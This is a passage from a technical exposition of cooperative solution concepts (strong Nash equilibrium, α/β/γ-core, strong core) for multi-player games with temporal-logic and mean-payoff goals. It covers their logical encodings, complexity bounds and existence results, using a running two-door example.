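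Other games have no strong Nash equilibrium. Heads or tails does not even have an ordinary one in pure strategies.

Gutierrez and colleagues find it implausible that the remaining players would keep their strategies while a coalition changes its own. When players 1 and 3 plan to leave the halfway profile, they rely on player 2 to open the first door as before. If the players can negotiate, player 2 may hear of the plan and respond to it. Game theorists say such games have externalities, meaning that a coalition's success depends on what the players outside it do.

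### Beneficial deviations and the core

Gutierrez and colleagues therefore use a more cautious test. A joint strategy for a coalition C is a beneficial deviation from a profile if

1. every member of C loses under the profile, and
2. every member of C wins if C plays the joint strategy, whatever the other players do.

The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

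The profile in which nobody pushes is not in the core, because all three players can deviate together, leaving nobody to stop them. But the halfway profile is in the core. Its losers, players 1 and 3, cannot force b from s0 because player 2 could keep the first door shut. All three players together could force b, but player 2 already wins and so gains nothing by joining.

If player 2 kept the first door shut, they would never reach a. The halfway profile is therefore stable only because of a threat that, if carried out, would prevent player 2 from achieving their own goal.

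### What might the outsiders do?

Economists have defined several versions of the core, which differ in how they expect the outsiders to react. Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi (2024), in *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games*, survey them for games in which a coalition adds up its members' payoffs and can share the total. They define what a coalition S is worth when its members choose a, the outsiders choose b, and member i receives uᵢ(a, b):

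- α-core: the worth of S is max over a of min over b of Σ uᵢ(a, b). The coalition chooses first, and the outsiders then do as much damage as they can.
- β-core: the worth of S is min over b of max over a of Σ uᵢ(a, b). The outsiders choose first, and the coalition makes its best reply.
- γ-core: the outsiders split up, and each plays a best reply to the coalition and to the other outsiders. The coalition also plays a best reply, and its worth is what it gets in the resulting equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the one that is best for the coalition counts.

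An agreement is stable if it gives every coalition at least its worth.

Heads or tails shows that the order of choices can matter. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0. Under the α definition, each player alone is worth 0, because the opponent can answer with the side that makes the player lose. Under the β definition, each player alone is worth 1, because the player sees the opponent's choice first. The two players together can only get 1, so they cannot both receive what they are worth, and the β-core is empty.

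Players cannot share the satisfaction of a temporal goal, so for yes-or-no goals we must require every member of the coalition to win. Gutierrez and colleagues use the α version, in which a coalition needs one joint strategy that works against everything the outsiders might do. In the β version, it needs a successful reply to each joint strategy of the outsiders. We compared these two quantifier orders for ATL*. In turn-based games they are equivalent, so the α-core and the β-core are the same.

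The table applies the four concepts to two profiles:

| Concept | Assumption about the outsiders | Is the halfway profile stable? | Is "both choose heads" stable in heads or tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Nash equilibrium | They keep their strategies | no | no |
| α-core | They may do anything in response to the deviation | yes | yes |
| β-core | They may do anything, but the coalition knows what they will do | yes | no |
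| γ-core | Each of them plays a best reply | no | undefined for pure strategies |

The γ-core excludes the halfway profile because when players 1 and 3 push, player 2's best reply is to push too. The heads-or-tails game has no pure equilibrium from which to determine a player's worth.

Chakrabarti and colleagues report that if the outsiders always have exactly one equilibrium once a coalition has committed to a strategy, then the γ-core lies inside the β-core, and the β-core inside the α-core. They call this assumption a severe restriction. Gutierrez and colleagues leave the β-core and γ-core for later work, and they describe the β-core inconsistently. One passage agrees with the definition above, but in another, a deviation only has to succeed against at least one way the outsiders might group themselves. From here on, "the core" means the α-core.

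### Why the core is never empty

Gutierrez and colleagues call a coalition *fulfilled* if it has a joint strategy that achieves the goals of all its members whatever the others do. A coalition therefore has a beneficial deviation exactly when it is fulfilled and all its members currently lose. So a profile is in the core if and only if every fulfilled coalition contains at least one winner.

In the two-door game, the only fulfilled coalition is the one with all three players, so every profile with at least one winner is in the core. If we change player 2's goal from F a to F b, the players win or lose together, and the core contains only profiles that reach b. Non-cooperative synthesis failed under Nash equilibrium in this same variant.

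A fulfilled coalition need not get everything it could force. Suppose player 1 makes a single choice between up and down and wins either way, while player 2 wants up and player 3 wants down. Players 1 and 3 form a fulfilled coalition, yet the profile in which player 1 chooses up is in the core. Player 3 loses, but player 1 gains nothing by switching to down.

To prove that every game with yes-or-no goals has a profile in the core, we can construct one:

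1. Start with any profile. If it is in the core, stop.
2. Otherwise, some coalition D₁ of losers has a beneficial deviation. Let its members switch to it and never change their strategies again. They now win whatever anyone else does.
3. If the new profile is not in the core either, some coalition D₂ of its losers has a beneficial deviation. D₂ contains nobody from D₁, because the members of D₁ all win. Let D₂ switch as well. The strategies of D₁ work whatever D₂ does, and those of D₂ work whatever D₁ does, so all members of both coalitions now win.
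4. Continue in the same way until the profile is in the core.

Each repetition guarantees the goal of at least one more player, so with n players the construction stops after at most n switches. If we start with a profile in which some fulfilled coalition plays its winning strategy, we end with a core profile in which every member of that coalition wins.

In their version of the proof, Gutierrez and colleagues argue that the set of losers shrinks each time, which is not always true. Suppose player 2 alone decides which of two players wins. If player 2 switches from letting player 1 win to winning, player 1 becomes the only loser in place of player 2. Their theorem is still correct, because the set of players whose goals are guaranteed does grow.

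The construction works because a player who has won cannot do better. When players care about degrees of success, existence theorems usually need further conditions. For example, *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) gives a result for payoffs that are continuous and quasi-concave. Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two profiles is at least as good for a player as the worse of the two.

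### A formula for the core

E-Core is the problem of deciding whether some profile in the core satisfies an LTL formula φ, and A-Core whether all of them do. They are the counterparts of E-Nash and A-Nash. Write γᵢ for player i's goal and N for the set of all players. The ATL* formula for E-Core has three parts:

1. ⟨⟨N⟩⟩(φ ∧ ⋀ᵢ∈W γᵢ ∧ ⋀ⱼ∉W ¬γⱼ) means that some run satisfies φ and makes exactly the players in W win.
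2. ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩ ⋀ⱼ∈L γⱼ means that coalition L is not fulfilled. We need this for every non-empty set L of players outside W.
3. A disjunction over all sets W ⊆ N joins these conditions, because we do not know in advance who wins.

The whole formula is

⋁ over W ⊆ N of ( ⟨⟨N⟩⟩(φ ∧ ⋀ᵢ∈W γᵢ ∧ ⋀ⱼ∉W ¬γⱼ) ∧ ⋀ over non-empty L ⊆ N∖W of ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩ ⋀ⱼ∈L γⱼ )

Najib adds the word "non-empty", which is missing from the formula that Gutierrez and colleagues give. Without it, L could be the empty coalition, whose goals would all count as fulfilled because it has none, and the formula would be false in every game.

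We can try the formula on the two-door game with φ = G ¬b, to find out whether a core profile can miss b:

- For W = ∅, the run that stays at s0 passes part 1. But all three players are losers, and together they can force all their goals, so part 2 fails for L = {1,2,3}.
- For W = {2}, the run that stays at s1 passes part 1. The possible coalitions of losers are {1}, {3} and {1,3}, and none of them can force F b, so part 2 holds too.

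The answer to E-Core is therefore yes, and the answer to A-Core for F b is no. The answer to A-Core for F a is yes because every core profile opens at least the first door.

Najib explains why such a formula is possible even though ATL* cannot name a strategy profile. The test in part 2 depends only on which players lose under the profile, and the disjunction lists every possible set of losers. With numerical payoffs, a deviation would have to beat the payoffs of the particular profile, so this encoding no longer works. Because ATL* cannot name a profile, the formula can check whether a suitable profile exists, but not whether a proposed profile is suitable. *Reasoning about Quality and Fuzziness of Strategic Behaviours* (2019) expresses that second test in a quantitative extension of Strategy Logic.

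The formula also shows that E-Core has the same answer for any two bisimilar games. Two games are bisimilar if their states can be matched so that matching states have the same labels and the same joint actions lead from them to matching states. Before checking the core, an analyst can therefore merge states that behave identically. Merging is not safe in general for Nash equilibria when players see only the states, because it may hide who deviated.

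### How hard are the problems about the core?

With only one player, all the problems in the table are PSPACE-complete. For two or more players, Gutierrez and colleagues prove the following:

| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled coalition | Can a given coalition force the goals of all its members? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| E-Core | Does some core profile satisfy φ? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
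| A-Core | Do all core profiles satisfy φ? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Core membership | Is a given profile in the core? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Beneficial deviation | Is a given joint strategy a beneficial deviation from a given profile? | PSPACE-complete |

A coalition C is fulfilled if and only if ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ ⋀ᵢ∈C γᵢ is true, so any method for checking ATL* formulas can decide whether it is. The formula for E-Core involves exponentially many sets of players, but an exponential number of checks still fits within a doubly exponential time bound. An algorithm for A-Core looks for a core profile that satisfies ¬φ. For core membership, the profile consists of finite-state machines, so an algorithm finds who wins on the run they produce, then checks whether any coalition of losers is fulfilled.

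The lower bounds come from ordinary synthesis, as for E-Nash. In a turn-based game where player 1 has goal ψ and player 2 has goal ¬ψ, some core profile satisfies ψ exactly when player 1 can force ψ.

Checking a given deviation is easier because the coalition's strategies are part of the input, so the algorithm does not have to search for them:

1. Run the original profile and check that every member of the coalition loses.
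2. Build the product of the game and the machines that carry out the deviation. Only the outsiders have choices left in this product.
3. Treat the outsiders as one player, and look for a run on which some member of the coalition loses. The deviation is beneficial if there is no such run.

Step 3 is ordinary LTL model checking, which needs no deterministic automaton and takes only polynomial space. For the halfway profile and the deviation in which players 1 and 3 always push, the check finds the run in which player 2 never pushes and rejects the deviation.

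A coalition can thus check a proposed plan with far less effort than it may need to find one.

### The strong core

The halfway profile survives because the core allows outsiders to punish a deviation at any cost to themselves. Gutierrez and colleagues define a second version, the strong core, in which a punishment counts only if everyone who won under the original profile still wins. A joint strategy for a coalition C is a strong beneficial deviation if

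1. every member of C loses under the original profile,
2. every member of C wins if C deviates and the others keep their strategies, and
3. every member of C also wins after any response by the others that leaves all the original winners winning.

The strong core contains the profiles from which no coalition has a strong beneficial deviation.

Players 1 and 3 can deviate from the halfway profile by pushing in every round. They both lose under that profile, so condition 1 holds. If player 2 opens the first door as before, the play reaches b, so condition 2 holds. Player 2, the only original winner, wins only if the first door opens, and players 1 and 3 then open the second, so condition 3 holds as well. The halfway profile is therefore not in the strong core, which consists of the profiles that reach b.

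If we change player 2's goal to G ¬b, the halfway profile is in the strong core, because player 2 can then keep the first door shut and still win, which makes the threat credible.

Every beneficial deviation is also a strong beneficial deviation, and a profile with a strong beneficial deviation cannot be a strong Nash equilibrium. The strong core is therefore a subset of the core and contains all the strong Nash equilibria. It can also contain profiles that are not strong Nash equilibria. In heads or tails, every profile is in the strong core because the winner can respond to any switch by the loser and still win.

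The test for credibility is sometimes too strict. In an example by Gutierrez and colleagues, two players each choose a or b once:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | player 1 |
| a | b | player 2 |
| b | a or b | nobody |

The profile in which both players choose a is in the core, because player 1 could punish player 2's switch to b by also choosing b. Gutierrez and colleagues regard this punishment as irrational, and the strong core excludes the profile. But once player 2 has switched, player 1 loses whether or not it punishes, so it has no reason to prefer either choice. Gutierrez and colleagues do not claim that their definition is always appropriate.

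The strong core is expressed in Strategy Logic instead of ATL*. The formula requires that *there is* a profile such that, for *every* deviation by a coalition of losers that succeeds against the original strategies, *there is* a response that keeps the original winners winning and makes some deviator lose. With these two quantifier alternations, the general algorithm for Strategy Logic takes triply exponential time, so E-Core and A-Core for the strong core are in 3EXPTIME. Core membership remains 2EXPTIME-complete, and checking a given deviation remains PSPACE-complete.

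E-Core for the strong core is also 2EXPTIME-hard, by the same lower bound as for the core. When two players have goals ψ and ¬ψ, any punishment that keeps the original winner winning also makes the deviator lose, so the core and the strong core are the same. A gap of one exponential remains between the lower and upper bounds for the strong core.

### When the strong core is empty

With two players, the strong core always contains a profile. Suppose it were empty. Then no profile would satisfy both goals, because neither player would want to deviate from such a profile. At least one goal would be satisfied by some profile, because otherwise nobody could gain by deviating. So some profile (f₁, f₂) has exactly one winner, say player 1. Since this profile is not in the strong core, player 2 has a strong beneficial deviation g₂, and player 2 is the only winner at (f₁, g₂). Since that profile is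 not in the strong core either, player 1 has a strong beneficial deviation g₁, and player 1 is the only winner at (g₁, g₂). So g₁ is a response to g₂ that keeps the original winner winning and makes player 2 lose, which contradicts the choice of g₂.

Gutierrez and colleagues prove the same for three players with a much longer case analysis. It is false for four players. They found a counterexample with a computer search through all games up to a certain size, and remark that it would have been hard to find by hand.

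In this game, each player chooses 0 or 1 once, and their choices together determine which of six outcomes occurs. A different pair of players wins in each outcome. In the table, 0110 means that players 1 and 4 choose 0 and players 2 and 3 choose 1.

| Winners | Joint choices that produce this outcome | Strong beneficial deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0000, 0001, 0100, 1100 | Player 3 chooses 1 |
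| 1 and 3 | 0010, 0011, 0110 | Players 2 and 4 choose 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0101, 1101, 1111 | Player 2 chooses 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1001, 1010, 1011, 1110 | Player 1 chooses 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0111 | Player 1 chooses 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 1000 | Player 1 chooses 0 |

In 0000, players 1 and 2 win. If player 3 switches to 1, the joint choice becomes 0010 and player 3 wins. Players 1 and 2 win together only if player 3 chooses 0, so after the switch no response keeps both of them winning. Condition 3 therefore holds because there are no such responses to consider. The same argument applies to the other rows, so every profile has a strong beneficial deviation.

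The earlier proof shows that the ordinary core of this game is not empty. In games with four or more players, excluding non-credible threats may therefore leave no stable agreement.

### One profile that serves many coalitions

An ATL* formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ concerns one coalition at a time, and two such formulas may rely on different strategies for the same player. Enqvist and Goranko (2022), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, introduce an operator that ties the strategies together. The formula

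⟨[C₁ ▷ θ₁; C₂ ▷ θ₂; …]⟩

means that there is a single strategy profile in which each listed coalition's part guarantees its goal. If the members of C₁ keep to their strategies, θ₁ holds whatever the others do, and likewise for the other coalitions.

Core stability requires only the operator with a single coalition in its list, which means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, so ATL* can already express it. A profile is in the core exactly when ⟨[C ▷ ⋀ᵢ∈C γᵢ]⟩ is false for every non-empty coalition C of players who lose under it. The halfway profile is in the core because ⟨[1 ▷ F b]⟩, ⟨[3 ▷ F b]⟩ and ⟨[1,3 ▷ F b]⟩ are all false.

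It does add something for strong Nash equilibrium, where the remaining players have to stop a deviation with the strategies they are already using. A strong Nash equilibrium of the two-door game in which only player 2 wins would require

⟨[1,2,3 ▷ F a ∧ G ¬b; 2 ▷ G ¬b]⟩

The first goal requires player 2's strategy to help open the first door if everyone cooperates. The second requires the same strategy to prevent b even if players 1 and 3 push in every round. No strategy does both, so the formula is false. The halfway profile is in the core because the core's definition allows player 2 to open the door under the agreement and switch to a different strategy after a deviation.

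The players in this logic see past actions as well as states, because they may have to know who deviated. In an example by Enqvist and Goranko, players 1 and 2 have to guarantee G p, and players 1 and 3 have to guarantee G q. The play reaches the same state whether player 2 or player 3 deviates. Player 1 must then preserve p if player 3 deviated, and q if player 2 did. A strategy that depends only on the states would prescribe the same action in both cases.

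Checking a fixed formula takes time polynomial in the size of the game. The known upper bound in the length of the formula is 2EXPTIME. The goals are simpler than in full LTL, since each is a single X, U or G formula or, in an extended version of the logic, a conjunction of these.

### Who enforces the agreement?

Gutierrez and colleagues assume that players can make binding agreements through some unspecified mechanism outside the game, such as a contract. The assumption matters because a profile in the core need not be a Nash equilibrium.

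Suppose players 1 and 2 always push and player 3 never does. Player 3 loses, though it could win by pushing at the second door. The profile is still in the core because player 3 cannot force b without help. If the agreement is not binding, player 3 will push and nobody will want to stop it. Every profile in heads or tails is also in the core, but the loser would switch sides without a binding agreement.

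The core therefore suits games in which a coalition has to announce its deviation before play begins, so that the other players can revise their strategies. It is of little use if players can deviate unannounced and win before anyone reacts. A game designer then needs at least a Nash equilibrium. Gutierrez and colleagues also mention coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which is meant for players who can talk freely beforehand but cannot make binding agreements.

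With yes-or-no goals, the members of a deviating coalition hardly need a contract among themselves, because they all win if they carry out the plan and none can gain by leaving it. The contract matters more for players who lose under the original agreement. Enqvist and Goranko point out that no punishment can deter these players, because they already have the worst possible result.

They propose an alternative that relies on neither contracts nor threats. A *co-equilibrium* is a profile that achieves a common goal if everyone follows it, and in which each player's own strategy also guarantees that player's individual goal even if all the others deviate. Their example is a pair of people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange passwords but do not trust each other. Let A mean that Alice has access to Bob's data, and B that Bob has access to Alice's. The formula

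⟨[Alice, Bob ▷ F(A ∧ B); Alice ▷ G(B → A); Bob ▷ G(A → B)]⟩

means that they can complete the exchange with strategies that protect each of them from being the only one to give up a password. Whether it is true depends on what actions they have. If each can only send a password or wait, for example, neither can risk sending first or trust the other to send at the same moment.

A co-equilibrium is very stable, but many games have none. The two-door game has none if the three players' goals are treated as individual goals, because nobody can open a door alone. Player 1 has to rely on both partners. A binding agreement would commit all three players from the start, even though player 1 needs only one partner at a time.

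## Does a stable agreement still exist when players value outcomes by degree?

For yes-or-no goals, the core always contains at least one profile, because a player who has won has nothing more to gain. But some players value outcomes by degree. A delivery company, for example, usually wants as many deliveries as it can get. With such numerical payoffs, a game of three or more players may have an empty core, which means it has no stable agreement.

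### Average payoffs

A mean-payoff game assigns a whole number to each player at each state, which is the player's weight there. If a run passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, player i's payoff is the long-run average of their weights:

payᵢ = lim inf, as T → ∞, of (wᵢ(s₀) + wᵢ(s₁) + … + wᵢ(s_T₋₁)) / T

The averages of an irregular run may swing up and down forever, and the lower limit (lim inf) is then the lowest level they keep approaching. On a lasso, the payoff is the average weight on the cycle, so the rounds before the cycle don't affect it.

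A coalition's joint strategy is now a beneficial deviation from a profile if it gives every member a strictly higher payoff than the profile does, whatever the outsiders do. The definition of the core is otherwise unchanged.

In the two-door game, let players 1 and 3 have a weight of 1 at s2, and player 2 a weight of 1 at both s1 and s2. All other weights are 0. The halfway profile, which stays at s1, has payoffs (0, 1, 0). It is still in the core, because players 1 and 3 cannot guarantee more than 0 and player 2 cannot get more than 1.

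### Three players who cannot settle

Gutierrez and colleagues give a game with an empty core. At the initial state P, each of three players chooses H or T:

- If players 1 and 2 both choose H, the play moves to R.
- If player 2 chooses T and player 3 chooses H, it moves to B.
- If players 1 and 3 both choose T, it moves to Y.
- Otherwise it stays at P.

The play never leaves R, B or Y. Each pair of players can therefore force one of these outcomes, whatever the third player does.

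| Final state | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | A pair that can do better | What the pair gets instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1, −1, −1 | 1 and 2, by forcing R | 2 and 1 |
| R | 2, 1, 0 | 2 and 3, by forcing B | 2 and 1 |
| B | 0, 2, 1 | 1 and 3, by forcing Y | 1 and 2 |
| Y | 1, 0, 2 | 1 and 2, by forcing R | 2 and 1 |

For every outcome, some pair of players would rather overturn it. This is true even though R, B and Y are permanent, because under the definition of the core, a coalition plans its deviation before play begins.

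The game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which players 1 and 2 always choose H and player 3 always chooses T. Player 1 already gets the highest possible payoff, player 2 could only keep the play at P by deviating, and player 3 cannot change the outcome. Heads or tails is the opposite case, with a non-empty core but no pure Nash equilibrium.

In the existence proof for yes-or-no goals, one coalition after another switches to a winning strategy and keeps it. Nobody leaves such a coalition, because its members have all won. Here, players 2 and 3 can switch from R to B, but player 3 then gets only 1 and can get 2 by joining player 1. The coalitions overlap, and the switching can go on forever. If each player wanted only a payoff of at least 1, R would be stable, because players 1 and 2 would be satisfied and player 3 could do nothing alone.

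### Why two players can always agree

Gutierrez and colleagues prove that the core is never empty with one or two players. For two players, a short argument is enough:

1. Let v₁ and v₂ be the highest payoffs that each player can guarantee alone. If both play strategies that guarantee these payoffs, the resulting run gives player 1 at least v₁ and player 2 at least v₂.
2. Among all the runs that do so, choose one with the largest total payoff.
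3. Neither player can guarantee more alone, and the two cannot both gain by deviating together, because their total would then be larger.

Three players may fail at the first step, because the guarantees of overlapping pairs can conflict.

Step 2 needs strategies with unlimited memory, because finite-state machines may have no best run. Suppose either player can end the game at the start, which gives both players 1 per round forever. If neither does, player 1 moves the play between two rooms. Each round in room A gives 3 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, each round in room B gives the reverse, and each move between the rooms takes a round that gives both players 0.

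If the play settles in one room, one player gets 0 and would rather end the game. If the players use finite-state machines to divide their time between the rooms, they repeat a fixed cycle, and both would gain from a cycle with longer stays and fewer walks. Ending the game is not stable either, because sharing the rooms can give both players almost 1.5. So the core for finite-state machines is empty. With unlimited memory, the players can stay for 1 round in each room, then 2, then 3 and so on. Both then get exactly 1.5, and this profile is in the core.

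### Taking turns requires memory

Even finite memory can achieve much more than no memory. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)* with two players and two tasks. At a state m, each player chooses L or R. If both choose L, they complete a task that gives player 1 a payoff of 1. If both choose R, they complete one that gives player 2 a payoff of 1. They return to m after either task. If their choices differ, they stay at m and receive nothing.

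When player 1 always chooses L and player 2 always chooses R, both get 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can complete a task alone. It is not in the core, because the players can agree to alternate between the tasks. The run then repeats a four-state cycle that includes one task for each player, so each gets 1/4.

Like the robots at the two loading bays, the players have to remember which task they did last, because without memory they either do the same task forever or do none.

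In some core profiles of this game, one of the tasks does not recur infinitely often, although Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues say that both do in every core profile. If both players always choose L, player 1 gets 1/2, the most anyone can get. Player 2 gets 0 but cannot guarantee more alone, so the profile is in the core. The core excludes wasted time but allows any division of the work, however one-sided. A designer who wants an even split has to require it, which Najib's extension of ATL can express as a minimum average for every player.

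### What can a coalition guarantee?

To find a coalition's beneficial deviations, we need to know which combinations of payoffs it can guarantee. As with ATL*, the algorithm solves a game between the coalition and a single opponent. Each position now has a weight for each coalition member, and the coalition wins if every member's average weight reaches a given threshold.

A coalition may have no single best guarantee, because raising one member's payoff can lower another's. Gutierrez and colleagues show that deciding whether a coalition can guarantee a given list of payoffs is coNP-complete. The players outside the coalition never need memory, so a memoryless strategy for them is a short proof that the coalition cannot guarantee those payoffs. The coalition may need infinite memory. Najib notes that if the coalition must use memoryless strategies, the problem is NP-complete, because the coalition's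 strategy is then a short proof that it can guarantee the payoffs.

Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues compute the full set of guarantees with a result by Brenguier and Raskin:

1. Fix a memoryless strategy for the outsiders, so that only the coalition has choices left.
2. The play must eventually settle in a part of the graph where the coalition can return to every position it visits. List the cycles there that repeat no position, and compute the members' average payoffs on each.
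3. The coalition can divide its time between these cycles in any proportion. It can therefore achieve every weighted average of their payoffs, and anything lower.
4. Combine the results for all the parts in which the play could settle.
5. Do the same for every memoryless strategy of the outsiders, and keep the payoffs that the coalition can achieve against all of them.

In the two-task game, the coalition of both players leaves no one outside it. The cycles have payoffs (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2) and (0, 0), which are the corners of a triangle. The even split (1/4, 1/4) is the midpoint of the side joining the first two.

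In the game with the empty core, R, B and Y are separate parts of the graph, so the players cannot divide their time between them. If they could spend a third of the time in each, all three players would get an average of 1.

### A geometric test for the core

The set of payoffs that a coalition can guarantee consists of finitely many regions, each defined by a list of linear inequalities of the form a·x ≤ b. A coalition has a beneficial deviation from a profile exactly when the profile's payoffs lie strictly inside one of its regions, because all its members can then get more.

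For a profile to be stable, its payoffs must therefore reach or exceed at least one side of every region, which means that a·x ≥ b for one of the region's inequalities. This leads to the test that Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues prove correct for unlimited memory:

1. Choose one inequality from every region of every coalition, and reverse it.
2. Check whether some combination of payoffs that all the players can achieve together satisfies all the reversed inequalities.

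The core is non-empty if and only if some choice of inequalities passes. In the three-player example, the pairs impose these conditions:

| Pair | Payoffs it can guarantee | Condition for stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ ≥ 2 or x₂ ≥ 1 |
| 2 and 3 | x₂ ≤ 2 and x₃ ≤ 1 | x₂ ≥ 2 or x₃ ≥ 1 |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ ≤ 1 and x₃ ≤ 2 | x₁ ≥ 1 or x₃ ≥ 2 |

The payoffs at Y violate the first condition, those at R violate the second, and those at B violate the third. The payoffs at P violate all three. If we raise every player's weight at P from −1 to 1, the payoffs (1, 1, 1) satisfy all three conditions, and staying at P is in the core. Raising the weights only to 0 would not be enough.

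Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues suggest that subsidies of this kind, or social norms, might remedy an empty core. They also conjecture that quasi-concavity, a condition in earlier existence theorems, is important for keeping the core non-empty.

They state their theorem for finite-state strategies, but the payoffs that pass the test may require unlimited memory. In the game with two rooms, (1.5, 1.5) passes although no finite-state profile achieves it. The test for deviations does not have this problem, because a deviation has to be strictly better and, as Najib notes, finite-state strategies can come as close as we like to any guaranteed payoffs.

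### How hard are these problems?

Some of the problems belong to classes between NP and PSPACE, which are defined by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate. Σ₂ᴾ covers questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, …?", and Σ₃ᴾ adds another "there is" after "for every y". Π₂ᴾ and Π₃ᴾ cover the same questions with the yes and no answers swapped.

The core is non-empty exactly when *there are* payoffs such that, for *every* coalition and *every* list of payoffs its members would prefer, *there is* a strategy with which the outsiders can stop the coalition from getting them. The problem is in Σ₃ᴾ because the condition has this form and because the geometric test also implies that if suitable payoffs exist, some can be written with few digits.

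Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues summarise the complexity as follows. A dash means that they give no result.

| Problem | Finite memory | Memoryless | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a coalition guarantee its members more than given payoffs? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | – | – |
| Does a given profile have a beneficial deviation? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete | – |
| Is a given profile in the core? | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete | – |
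| Is there a stable profile? | Σ₃ᴾ-complete | in Σ₂ᴾ | NP-complete |
| Does some stable profile satisfy an LTL formula? | PSPACE-complete | – | PSPACE-complete |
| Do all stable profiles satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete | – | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some stable profile satisfy a GR(1) formula? | Σ₃ᴾ-complete | in Σ₂ᴾ | NP-complete |
| Do all stable profiles satisfy it? | Π₃ᴾ-complete | in Π₂ᴾ | coNP-complete |

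The upper bounds for finite memory in the last five rows depend on the geometric theorem or similar reasoning, so they are reliable only if strategies may use unlimited memory.

With finite memory, checking a given profile appears harder than deciding whether any stable profile exists, because the profile's payoffs are hard to compute. If each of 30 players has a machine with two internal states, the machines together can act as a binary counter that takes about a billion rounds to repeat. An algorithm can follow such a run in polynomial space, but not in polynomial time. With memoryless strategies, the run repeats as soon as it revisits a state.

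Gutierrez and colleagues prove NP-hardness for memoryless strategies by creating one player for each clause of a Boolean formula. The players currently get 0 but can agree to follow a loop that passes through either "x is true" or "x is false" for each variable x. A player gets 1 whenever the loop makes part of their clause true. A memoryless coalition repeats the same choices on every lap, so all its members gain only if a single assignment satisfies the whole formula. With memory, the coalition could make every variable true on one lap and false on the next, so everyone would gain even if the formula had no solution.

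### Adding a temporal property

The PSPACE bound for LTL is much lower than the 2EXPTIME bound for the same question when the players themselves have LTL goals. With numerical payoffs, no coalition has to force an LTL formula, and the property only has to hold on one run. An algorithm can therefore proceed in three steps:

1. Guess a payoff for each player.
2. Check that no coalition can guarantee all its members more.
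3. Look for a run that satisfies the formula and gives every player at least the guessed payoff.

The version by Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues also rejects runs that pass through a later state from which some coalition could guarantee more. This test is stricter than their definition of the core. In the two-door game, it would reject the halfway profile, because players 1 and 3 can force b once the first door is open. Checking only the initial state corrects the algorithm without raising its complexity.

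The problem is PSPACE-hard even if all weights are 0. Every profile is then in the core, so the problem becomes deciding whether some run satisfies the formula.

The third step is easier for formulas in GR(1), the "if … then" fragment of LTL. A run satisfies such a formula if some condition in the "if" part holds only finitely often, or if every condition in the "then" part holds infinitely often. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues write a linear program for each possibility. Each program has a solution exactly when a suitable run of that kind exists. Linear programs take polynomial time to solve, so the complexity depends on the search for stable payoffs, not on the formula.

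### When chance affects the play

In a stochastic game, a joint action determines only the probabilities of the next states, and players may randomise. A common approach counts a temporal goal as achieved if it holds with probability one. Such goals are again yes-or-no, so the core is never empty.

Randomising can change what a player can guarantee. Suppose two players choose heads or tails in every round. Player 1 wants the choices to match at least once, and player 2 wants them never to match. With pure strategies, player 1 cannot force a match, and some core profiles never produce one. But if player 1 tosses a coin in every round, a match occurs with probability one whatever player 2 does. Player 1 therefore wins in every core profile of the stochastic version.

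In *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues (2021) study games with finitely many states and LTL goals that must hold with probability one. They show that checking LTL properties of the core is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity class as for games without chance.

The problem can become undecidable if there are infinitely many states. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (Stan, Najib and colleagues, 2023) models players who communicate through an unreliable queue. A joint action may add a message, remove the oldest one or leave the queue unchanged, and every waiting message has a fixed chance of disappearing in each round. The queue can grow without limit, so the game has infinitely many states. In one example, a sender tries to transmit messages of two types. An attacker can scramble a message by guessing its type as it is sent, but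 cannot scramble two in a row.

For LTL goals that must hold with probability one, Stan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether some or all core profiles satisfy a given property. The problem becomes decidable if each player wants only to reach certain configurations or to stay within them, and the property concerns reaching them, staying within them or visiting them infinitely often. The chance of losing a message doesn't affect the answer, provided it is strictly between 0 and 1. Their algorithm allows strategies with infinite memory, because when players are restricted to finite memory, there can be games in which neither a coalition nor its opponents have a winning strategy.

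## How can a leader choose a different partner in each round?

In the two-door game, player 1 cannot force b with only player 2 or only player 3 as a partner. Player 1 can reach b by working with player 2 until the first door opens and with player 3 after that, so neither partner has to commit to more than one door.

Yilmaz and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure that computes, for each state, whom a leader should team up with and what the two should do. They compare the leader to a restaurant manager who assigns some waiter robots to rearrange a table while the others keep delivering orders.

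### How a round works

Yilmaz and colleagues make player 1 the leader and allow only coalitions of the leader and one partner. Each round has four steps:

1. The leader announces a partner and an action for each of the two, or announces only its own action.
2. The partner accepts if, by its own ranking of outcomes, it does no worse than it could guarantee by staying out of every coalition.
3. Each remaining player chooses an action, knowing the announcement.
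4. The joint action determines the next state.

In step 2, the partner must accept any proposal that leaves it no worse off. The other players hear the announcement before they act, so they have dependent strategies like those of Newman and colleagues.

The model is a variation on Stackelberg-Nash games, in which a leader moves first and the followers play a Nash equilibrium. Yilmaz and colleagues replace the equilibrium with their own notion of admissible strategies.

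### Rankings with gaps

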